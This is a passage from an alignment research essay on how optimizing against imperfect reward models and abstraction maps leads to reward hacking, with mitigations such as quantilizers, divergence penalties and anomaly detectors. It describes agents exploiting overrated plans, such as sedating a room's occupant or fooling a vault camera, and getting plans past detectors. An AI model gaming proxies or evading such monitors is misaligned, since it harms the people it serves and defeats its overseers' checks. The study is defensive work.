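Their repair depended on the kind of failures the model learned from. Training on altered demonstrations produced an average gap of 0.124 between the values of successes and failures, while training on an equal number of failures from the robot's ordinary attempts produced a gap of only 0.014. One likely reason is that an ordinary failure shows what happened after one action, while an altered demonstration shows what a different action would have done in the same situation. This is close to the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it.

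World models can overestimate or underestimate how often a policy succeeds. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and true success rates for four robot policies. Its baseline models often showed completed tasks after failed grasps. The straight line fitted to their results implies that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time, while a policy that always succeeds would be rated about correctly. In *ViTacWorld* (2026), the model underestimated real success by 9 points on average over 600 paired trials.

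In both comparisons the error was in prediction, because the same standard of success applied to real and imagined attempts. Errors of 9 points were too small to make a hopeless policy look better than a good one. But nobody had optimized these policies against the models under test, so larger errors may have gone unnoticed.

### From wrong predictions to wrong rewards

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if a faulty world model causes two policies to be ranked in the wrong order, some faulty reward function would produce the same wrong order even if every prediction were correct. The converse is false. Suppose an agent gets a point whenever it presses the left button, whatever happens next. No prediction error can change how its policies rank, but a reward function that counts the right button instead would reverse the ranking.

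Learned reward models are the best-studied source of such errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure the damage. To avoid paying people for huge numbers of judgements, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between 100,000 pairs of responses from a language model. They then optimized the language model's responses against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

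Both kinds of reward model take the same finished text as input, so neither has to predict anything. The error is in the valuation, so it corresponds to translation error.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When the optimizer picked the best of n responses, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original language model. The constant α describes the initial benefit of optimization, and β describes how quickly errors eat into it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

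Picking the best of n moves along this curve slowly, because the divergence is only ln n − (n − 1)/n. If the peak came at n = 100, the optimizer would have to search about 5 million responses to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself, followed a slightly different curve:

gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

It needed far more divergence to achieve the same improvement, so an equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization pressure when the methods differ.

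Larger reward models and more data both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in gold scores, so the errors must have had non-normal tails or depended on the responses.

### What more data buys

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of search.

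This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. (Growth in proportion to ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%.) They also proved a limit in a simplified setting:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true values, K is the largest allowed divergence from the original model, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the optimizer has no information about the rest. At best, it can find the top response among those 2M, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

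With p = 1 and no constraint on divergence, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit on the gain by about 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The proof assumes that each response's value is independent of the others, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalize, and these had to do so for the new prompts, so the theory can't fully explain why the formula fits so well. If the pattern also holds for abstraction maps that an AI learns from human judgements, collecting more judgements will be a slow way to make those maps safe to optimize.

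True value can also fall early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward and tested early versions on 84 held-out questions.

| Training step, out of 476 | Proxy reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Eighty-four questions is a small test, but the final result is clear because accuracy on a larger set of 320 was 43 percentage points lower after training than before. The answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The proxy scored finished answers wrongly, so this is again an error of valuation.

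*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that a rise followed by a fall in the true score is only one possible pattern. The true score can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. In one case the paper describes, a prompt change raised a system's score for well-aligned explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

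### How often does the true reward fall?

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to estimate how common the rise and fall is. They generated small environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, and gave each one a random true reward. To make proxies of varying quality, they mixed the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions. They optimized each proxy with increasing pressure, starting from nearly random behaviour. The agent had an exact model of its environment, so all the error was in the reward.

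In 19.3% of the experiments, drawn from 30,400 data points, the true reward ended lower than it had been under weaker optimization. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that nearly any imperfect proxy reverses some preference between policies, but in the other experiments, about four in five, the agent never encountered a reversal that made further optimization harmful. The true reward in those experiments might still have levelled off well below its maximum. The 19.3% figure depends on the chosen mix of environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems.

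Their explanation is geometric. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a solid shape with flat sides and corners. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy gets more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The angle θ between a proxy's direction and that of the true reward measures the proxy's quality.

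A walk across a field with a straight wall works the same way. Suppose the proxy gives one point for each kilometre north, while the true reward gives one point for each kilometre north and one for each kilometre east, so the angle between the two reward directions is 45°. The agent walks north, and both scores rise until it reaches the wall. To keep going north, it must then follow the wall, which runs two kilometres west for every kilometre north. Each kilometre north still adds a point to the proxy, but the true reward now falls by a point, because the agent gains one point for going north and loses two for going west.

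The wall represents a limit on what policies can do, such as when the agent already takes an action all the time and can't take it more often. Until the agent reaches such a limit, optimizing any proxy within 90° of the true reward increases the true reward. Each new limit changes the direction of optimization, and the new direction is more likely to reduce the true reward when θ is large. Stronger optimization brings the agent to more of these limits.

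This picture leads to a stopping rule. The agent should stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible slope of the proxy)

In the field, the steepest slope is one point per kilometre and sin 45° is about 0.71, so the agent stops when it would earn less than about 0.71 points per kilometre. Walking north earns one point per kilometre, so it continues. Walking along the wall would earn only 0.45, so it stops at the wall, where the true reward is highest on its path.

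To apply this rule, the agent only needs to know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, not which direction the true reward points. This makes the rule pessimistic. If the true reward pointed northwest, it would also be 45° from the proxy, and following the wall would increase the true reward substantially, but the rule would still stop the agent.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the stopping rule prevented the fall in every case. Using it also meant losing between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If designers underestimate θ, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule. For an abstraction map, θ would have to cover the translation error, which is hard to measure.

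### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

In all of these experiments, the optimizer selected behaviour. Researchers who try to explain neural networks also optimize the abstraction map. They search for a map from the network's internal states to an algorithm's variables with high interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree).

Such a map usually starts with a reversible transformation of the internal state, then reads each variable from a separate part of the result. Most researchers allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, practically any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it.

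The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed, as sentences can. Each layer's state must identify the input, and each layer must have some state that leads to each possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and must solve the task. Under these conditions, some map achieves perfect accuracy. Roughly, an internal state that identifies the input also determines every variable that any algorithm would compute from that input. A flexible map can extract those values and, after a swap, construct an internal state that leads to the required answer.

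The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. But they found such maps in practice too. Their task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and their algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. Their flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on held-out tests with language models that still had random weights and couldn't do the task. One model learned the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once that model was fully trained.

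Some attempts failed. In a simpler task about matching pairs of inputs, an algorithm that only copies the first input stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map was still too small for this algorithm.

This is a failure of translation. The consistency error is almost zero because both routes lead to the same answer, but the network may not use anything that corresponds to a variable labelled "order of the names". Interchange accuracy is a proxy for how faithfully a map describes the network, and a search over very flexible maps optimizes that proxy until it is no longer informative.

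The map's treatment of inputs and outputs was fixed in advance, and only its treatment of the variables between them could vary. This matters for human values, which are mostly about such hidden variables. If designers chose the map τ because it made the AI's model and the human model agree on everything observable, the variable for where the SmartVault's diamond is could still be meaningless.

Restricting maps to linear ones avoids the problem, but there is growing evidence that networks represent some concepts in other ways, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. No direct reply to them seems to have appeared in 2026. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies the related question of which changes to a representation preserve an abstraction. It takes the abstraction as given, so it doesn't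 help decide whether a fitted map was meaningful.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested a strong optimizer that acts through a causal abstraction between an AI's model and a human one. The bandit problems of Zennaro and colleagues come closest, because their agents choose actions across an abstraction map, but the researchers specify both of the small causal models, and neither comes from a person's understanding of the world. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls for testing world models under "adversarial or optimization-heavy use" to see whether a policy can exploit flaws such as false contacts between objects or loopholes in the reward. Those tests would measure prediction error under optimization pressure, but they wouldn't involve a human model.

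A small version of the missing test could use a heated room. The low-level model would be a detailed simulation of the air and the occupant, and the high-level model would be volunteers' expectations about heating and comfort. The experimenters would fit τ to rooms with ordinary heaters. An agent would then choose heating plans, either by planning in the human model or by predicting outcomes with the simulation and scoring them with τ.

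For each chosen plan, the experimenters would record the proxy value, the states that the two routes lead to, and the value volunteers assign the plan after exploring the full simulation. They would use these records to calculate each plan's consistency error and translation error. Measuring the same errors on randomly sampled ordinary plans would show how much optimization increases them, and whether the increase is close to the limit set by the density ratio.

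The experiment would need to vary the number of plans searched separately from the actions available, to see whether regret depends more on new abilities than on a longer search. A second version could replace τ's errors with random noise of the same average size, to test whether an abstraction's systematic errors are worse than random ones.

Obtaining the true values would again be the hardest part, because volunteers can misjudge the plans that exploit human mistakes. The experimenters could instead program a true value into the simulation, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. That would make regret easy to measure, but the test would no longer use human values.

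## How can the loss be limited while the map stays imperfect?

People lose value from an imperfect map only if the agent finds a plan that the map overrates, prefers it to a better one and carries it out. Designers can interfere with this process without perfecting the map by limiting how selectively the agent chooses, training the map for worse conditions, comparing it with other maps, or watching for signs that it has failed.

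### Picking at random from the good options

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely people are to take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy value and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was, and every other action drops to zero. The density ratio therefore never exceeds 1/q. If ε is the average error under the trusted distribution, then

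expected error ≤ ε / q

In the room where one heating pattern in 1,000 is bad and the human model overrates it by 10 points, ε is 0.01. With q = 0.1, the limit is 0.1, which is 10 times ε. The agent reaches this limit if the bad patterns have the highest scores, because they then make up 1% of the top tenth, and 1% of 10 points is 0.1. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, gives the same factor of 10 for any cost that the proxy leaves out.

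Picking the best of ten samples also keeps the density ratio at or below 10, but a quantilizer achieves the highest average score possible under that limit. It makes the best actions ten times as likely, starting with the highest-scoring, until their probabilities add up to 1. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, it averages 0.95, while the best of ten averages 0.91. Because no other policy under the same limit scores higher, the quantilizer's regret compared with any of them is at most 2ε/q.

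A smaller q raises the score but also the possible error. Suppose scores under the trusted distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average error is 0.01, and the proxy score is never below the true value.

| q | Average score | Largest possible error | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.01 | 4.99 |
| 0.1 | 9.50 | 0.10 | 9.40 |
| 0.05 | 9.75 | 0.20 | 9.55 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 8.95 |
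| 0.001 | 9.995 | 10.00 | about 0 |

The guarantee is best at a q of about 0.045. Designers can find that value only if they know ε or at least have some true values to calibrate with. The method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) has the same requirement. It uses samples of the true reward to tune the amount of search once, then keeps that amount fixed.

### When a quantilizer fails

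The guarantee allows a quantilizer to cause up to 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. For example, if ordinary decisions have an expected harm of 1,000 points and an equal expected benefit, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cause 10,000 points of expected harm without increasing the benefit.

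Repeated choices are another weakness. An agent that quantilizes two choices separately, with q = 0.125 each time, can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If it quantilizes the pair as one plan, the limit stays at 8, but the agent can't be as selective about each choice. In an extreme thought experiment, an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and each trade is a coin toss under the trusted distribution. No single trade becomes more than twice as likely. But if another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs the record as a program, the agent can write any program through its trades.

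*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer's guarantee also depends on which average of the proxy's errors designers know. Suppose a proxy overrates half of all actions by 10 points and underrates the other half by 10. The signed errors average zero, yet a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might pick only overrated actions. If designers know only the signed average, quantilizing has the best guarantee when the proxy never underrates an action by more than a known amount. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation of the trusted behaviour has any guarantee. The ε in the bound above averages the sizes of the errors, so they can't cancel out, but this average is harder to measure.

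Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three, the quantilizers did better than an agent that maximized the proxy. Compared with agents that imitated every demonstration, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, and the theorem doesn't cover the networks' approximation of a quantilizer.

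When q is moderate, an agent can draw many samples and rank them. When q is as small as one in a billion, the agent has to search instead, and it's unclear how to do that while keeping every density ratio below the limit. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called training a quantilizer an open problem.

Even when a quantilizer works as intended, it can't choose a plan that people would never think of, because such a plan has no probability under the trusted distribution. This rules out sedating the occupant, if nobody heats rooms that way, but also an ingenious new way to heat a room. An old objection to agents that settle for good enough is that they might build a maximizer to do the job for them. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will also avoid this if the trusted distribution makes such delegation sufficiently unlikely.

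### Charging for unusual behaviour

Instead of a fixed limit, designers can subtract a penalty that grows as the agent departs from a trusted policy. The usual penalty averages the logarithm of the density ratio, which lets an agent take rare, extreme actions almost for free when scores have heavy tails. *Correlated Proxies* recommends the chi-squared divergence, which averages the density ratio itself and subtracts 1:

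χ² = Σ π(a) × [π(a)/π₀(a)] − 1

Here π₀ is the trusted policy and π is the agent's policy. In the earlier example, the agent raised the probability of an outcome from one in a billion to 1%, and the logarithmic penalty was 0.15. The χ² for the same change would be about 100,000.

The guarantee assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the trusted policy. If we measure both gains over that policy in standard deviations, then

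true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least 0.375. If the right side of the inequality is positive, the agent has improved on the trusted policy. There may be no policy that makes it positive, but staying with the trusted policy always gives zero. As with the quantilizer, the agent must never do anything the trusted policy never does.

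To estimate r, people only have to judge situations that the trusted policy produces. This is easier than judging strange plans, but people can still get it wrong.

The penalty should cover the states the agent reaches as well as its actions. *Correlated Proxies* illustrates this with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward partly rewards saving money. A policy can stay close to the trusted one by giving only slightly less insulin each time, but the small differences add up and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward in three simulations, where higher is better.

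| | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Logarithmic penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The χ² penalty on states and actions achieved 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the glucose simulation, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. These figures use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, as judged by the true reward, which designers normally can't see.

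Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but choose the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward with correlation r. Their solution is again a penalty on χ², with a slightly different formula. In the example above, it guarantees a gain of 0.41 instead of 0.375. In five test environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those from *Correlated Proxies*. The correlation does not constrain the true reward in states that the trusted policy never visits, so the least favourable reward there can be arbitrarily low.

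All of this takes the trusted policy as given. If an AI learns that policy by imitating people, it may give some probability to things they would never do, because the data don't rule those things out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes the resulting rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". The paper argues instead for a pessimistic imitator that implements "Don't do anything I might never do" and asks for help when it is unsure. If the imitator is pessimistic enough, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the real person. In the extreme case, though, the imitator gives every action zero probability, and the agent can do nothing without help.

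### Training the map for bad conditions

The methods described so far do not change the map. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* instead looks for a map that stays accurate when background conditions change. For example, someone might fit a map for a heated room to data from mild winters and then use it in a severe one.

The method, called DiRoCA, begins with the distribution of background conditions in the data and considers every distribution within a chosen distance of it, known as the radius. It then solves

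min over τ of max over background distributions of the average over interventions of the error

In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. One shifts the background noise, within the radius, to make the two routes disagree as much as possible. The other adjusts τ to reduce that disagreement. The paper proves a limit on the result, which measures errors by their squares:

worst-case error ≤ average over interventions of (r_H + misfit + r_L × ‖τ‖)²

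The misfit is the gap between the two routes on the original data. The noise can shift by at most r_L in the low-level model and r_H in the high-level model, and τ multiplies the size of a low-level shift by at most ‖τ‖. If the misfit is 2, r_L and r_H are both 1, and ‖τ‖ is 0.5, allowing for these shifts raises the limit on the loss from 4 to 12.25.

A second theorem gives a radius large enough to include the true background distribution with high probability. This radius shrinks slowly as data accumulate. With six variables in the detailed model, halving it takes roughly 64 times as many samples, and with a thousand variables, more data would hardly shrink it.

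The researchers tested the maps on battery-manufacturing data and on images of coloured digits, after adding noise to all the test data. These were the average errors.

| | Batteries | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 357.4 | 470.7 |
| Same approach with a radius of zero | 320.2 | 22,200.7 |
| DiRoCA, radius from the theorem | 297.2 | 215.0 |
| DiRoCA, best radius tried | 268.4 | 48.2 |

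The gain is very large on the digits but modest on the batteries, given standard deviations of about 150. In the simulations with linear equations, however, the map trained without this protection (a radius of zero) was slightly better when there was little or no added noise.

An optimizing agent raises a different problem because it chooses its interventions, though not background conditions such as the weather. DiRoCA takes the worst case over background conditions but, "for computational practicality", only an average over interventions. If one heating pattern in 1,000 is bad, DiRoCA gives that pattern a thousandth of the weight, while the agent may choose it every time.

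One of the paper's tests suggests that protection against noise doesn't automatically extend to actions. In a simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, the researchers corrupted ω, the map between low-level and high-level interventions. DiRoCA's error was 459.1 with the theorem's radius and 305.5 with a radius of zero. The error was slightly lower, at 304.1, only with a radius that the researchers had picked for its performance and that was more than thirty times the theorem's.

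### Taking the worst case over interventions

For a short list of interventions, one could replace the average error with the maximum. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues already searched for maps that way, though without changing the background conditions. But a room with ten cells and 20 possible temperatures per cell has about 10 trillion settings. Finding the worst one would take a second optimizer that finds errors at least as well as the agent does. This optimizer wouldn't need human judges, because consistency error can be computed from the two models alone. But it couldn't find translation errors or try actions that nobody had given it.

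The human model might also be too coarse for any training to help. Suppose it predicts comfort from the mean temperature alone, and designers can change only its prediction for 21°C. Heating evenly actually gives 10 points of comfort and the hot corner gives 0, so a prediction of 5 minimizes the worst-case error, halving it from 10 to 5. But after subtracting energy, even heating scores 2 and the hot corner scores 4, so the agent still chooses the hot corner. To do better, the model needs another variable, such as the temperature of the coldest cell.

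A compromise would be to minimize the average error over the worst tenth of interventions, weighted by the trusted distribution. No policy with a density ratio of at most 10 can have a higher expected error than that average. Training the map this way would therefore suit a quantilizer with q = 0.1, without having to eliminate every rare error.

### Asking several maps

Designers who can't tell which of several maps is right can keep them all, score each action with every map, and choose the action whose lowest score is highest. Suppose comfort is based on the mean temperature in one map and on the temperature of the coldest cell in another. A third map also uses the mean, but classes any room with a running fan as draughty and uncomfortable. The scores include the cost of energy.

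| Action | Mean | Coldest cell | Draught | Lowest of the first two | Lowest of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even heating | 7 | 7 | −3 | 7 | −3 |
| Hot corner | 9 | −1 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| No heating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first two maps, the agent heats the room evenly. The third map blocks the only good action, and the agent leaves the room cold.

If at least one of the maps never overrates an action, the lowest score never exceeds the true value. Write m(a) for the lowest score of action a. If the agent chooses a and the best action is b, then

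G(a) ≥ m(a) ≥ m(b)

so its regret is at most G(b) − m(b), the amount by which the most pessimistic map underrates the best action. This holds however many actions the agent searches. In the table, the limit is 0 with two maps and 10 with three, when the actual regret is 7.

The condition fails if all the maps share an error. Maps trained on the same labels could easily do so, for instance if they all count an occupant who doesn't complain as comfortable. In the SmartVault, adding more human simulators to the candidate reporters wouldn't help, but one direct translator would be enough, because it would give a low score to any plan that only fools the camera.

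The scores also need a common scale. If one map scored everything 50 points lower than the others, its score would always be the lowest, and it alone would determine every choice. Liu and colleagues avoid this by requiring every candidate reward to have the same average and spread under the trusted policy.

A less cautious rule leaves out the most pessimistic maps. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) analyses people who judge an action by a chosen quantile of its possible outcomes, from the lowest to the highest. Suppose designers give the draught map a 5% chance of being right, the coldest-cell map 45% and the mean map 50%, and judge each action by its 10th percentile. Even heating then scores 7 and the hot corner −1, so the agent heats the room properly. But the agent no longer has the guarantee, and if the draught map is right, it has chosen the worst action in the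 table.

Designers can also subtract an estimate of uncertainty from a single score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for a language model that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score. The penalty should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. It prevents overestimates only if it is at least as large as the error in the score, and for some unusual answers it may be too small.

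### Noticing that the map has failed

An agent could also check its map before acting by comparing the two routes for its chosen plan. If they end more than δ apart, it stops and asks. *Research agenda*, by the alignment researcher Erik Jenner, describes the same comparison for abstractions of computations, such as those inside neural networks. Jenner expects most useful abstractions to be "leaky", meaning that the two routes agree only approximately.

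Any plan that passes the check has a consistency error of at most δ, so the check stops the plain hot corner. It also stops good plans that work for reasons the human model doesn't include, and each false alarm takes up someone's time.

The check can't reveal translation error, because a contented occupant and a sedated one can produce the same result on both routes. Jenner makes a related point that some abstractions agree perfectly but are useless, such as a copy of the full computation, which explains nothing because it keeps every detail.

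Mechanistic anomaly detection examines how the AI's model arrives at a prediction. A detector learns what normally happens inside the model in trusted cases and flags a prediction that comes about in another way. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this method to telling a diamond that is still in the vault from one that only appears on camera. Nobody has to define "diamond" or "comfortable" for the detector. If the occupant were sedated, the prediction of silence would depend on the drug and not on warm air, so the detector could catch a translation error that a comparison of routes would miss.

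The detector works only if the trusted cases are free of the problem. If some of those cases included sedated occupants, drug-induced silence would look normal. The detector can also flag an excellent new heating system, because that is unusual too.

So far, the detectors are unreliable. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many of them on language models trained on deliberately modified data, and they worked well on only some tasks. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat simpler ones that use only the network's activations. Detectors did better when they judged whole batches of cases, but that helps little if a single plan can do irreversible harm. The researchers didn't test whether someone could deliberately fool the detectors.

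That omission matters for an optimizer. Suppose a detector misses 1% of overrated plans. If the agent searches 1,000 overrated plans and discards those that the detector flags, about ten remain, and it may well choose one of them. It would be safer to run the detector only on the agent's final choice and stop the agent if the detector flags it. As long as the agent hasn't learned to avoid the detector, an overrated plan gets through only 1% of the time. If the agent may submit a new plan after every refusal, it needs about 100 attempts on average to get an overrated plan through.

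After an alarm, people can reject the plan or improve the map. Adding the coldest cell to the human model would deal with the hot corner. Adding a variable for sedatives would deal with the sedated occupant, but might not deal with one too drunk to complain. After each repair, the agent moves on to the highest-rated remaining plan, which may also be overrated.

Detection works better when the agent can't search for the detector's mistakes. Suppose a quantilizer draws its heating patterns from the trusted distribution and discards any that the detector flags. If the detector catches 99% of the bad patterns and flags few good ones, the average error among the remaining patterns falls from 0.01 to about 0.0001. With q = 0.1, the expected error is at most about 0.001. A maximizer with the same detector would still choose a bad pattern whenever one with a top score got past the detector.
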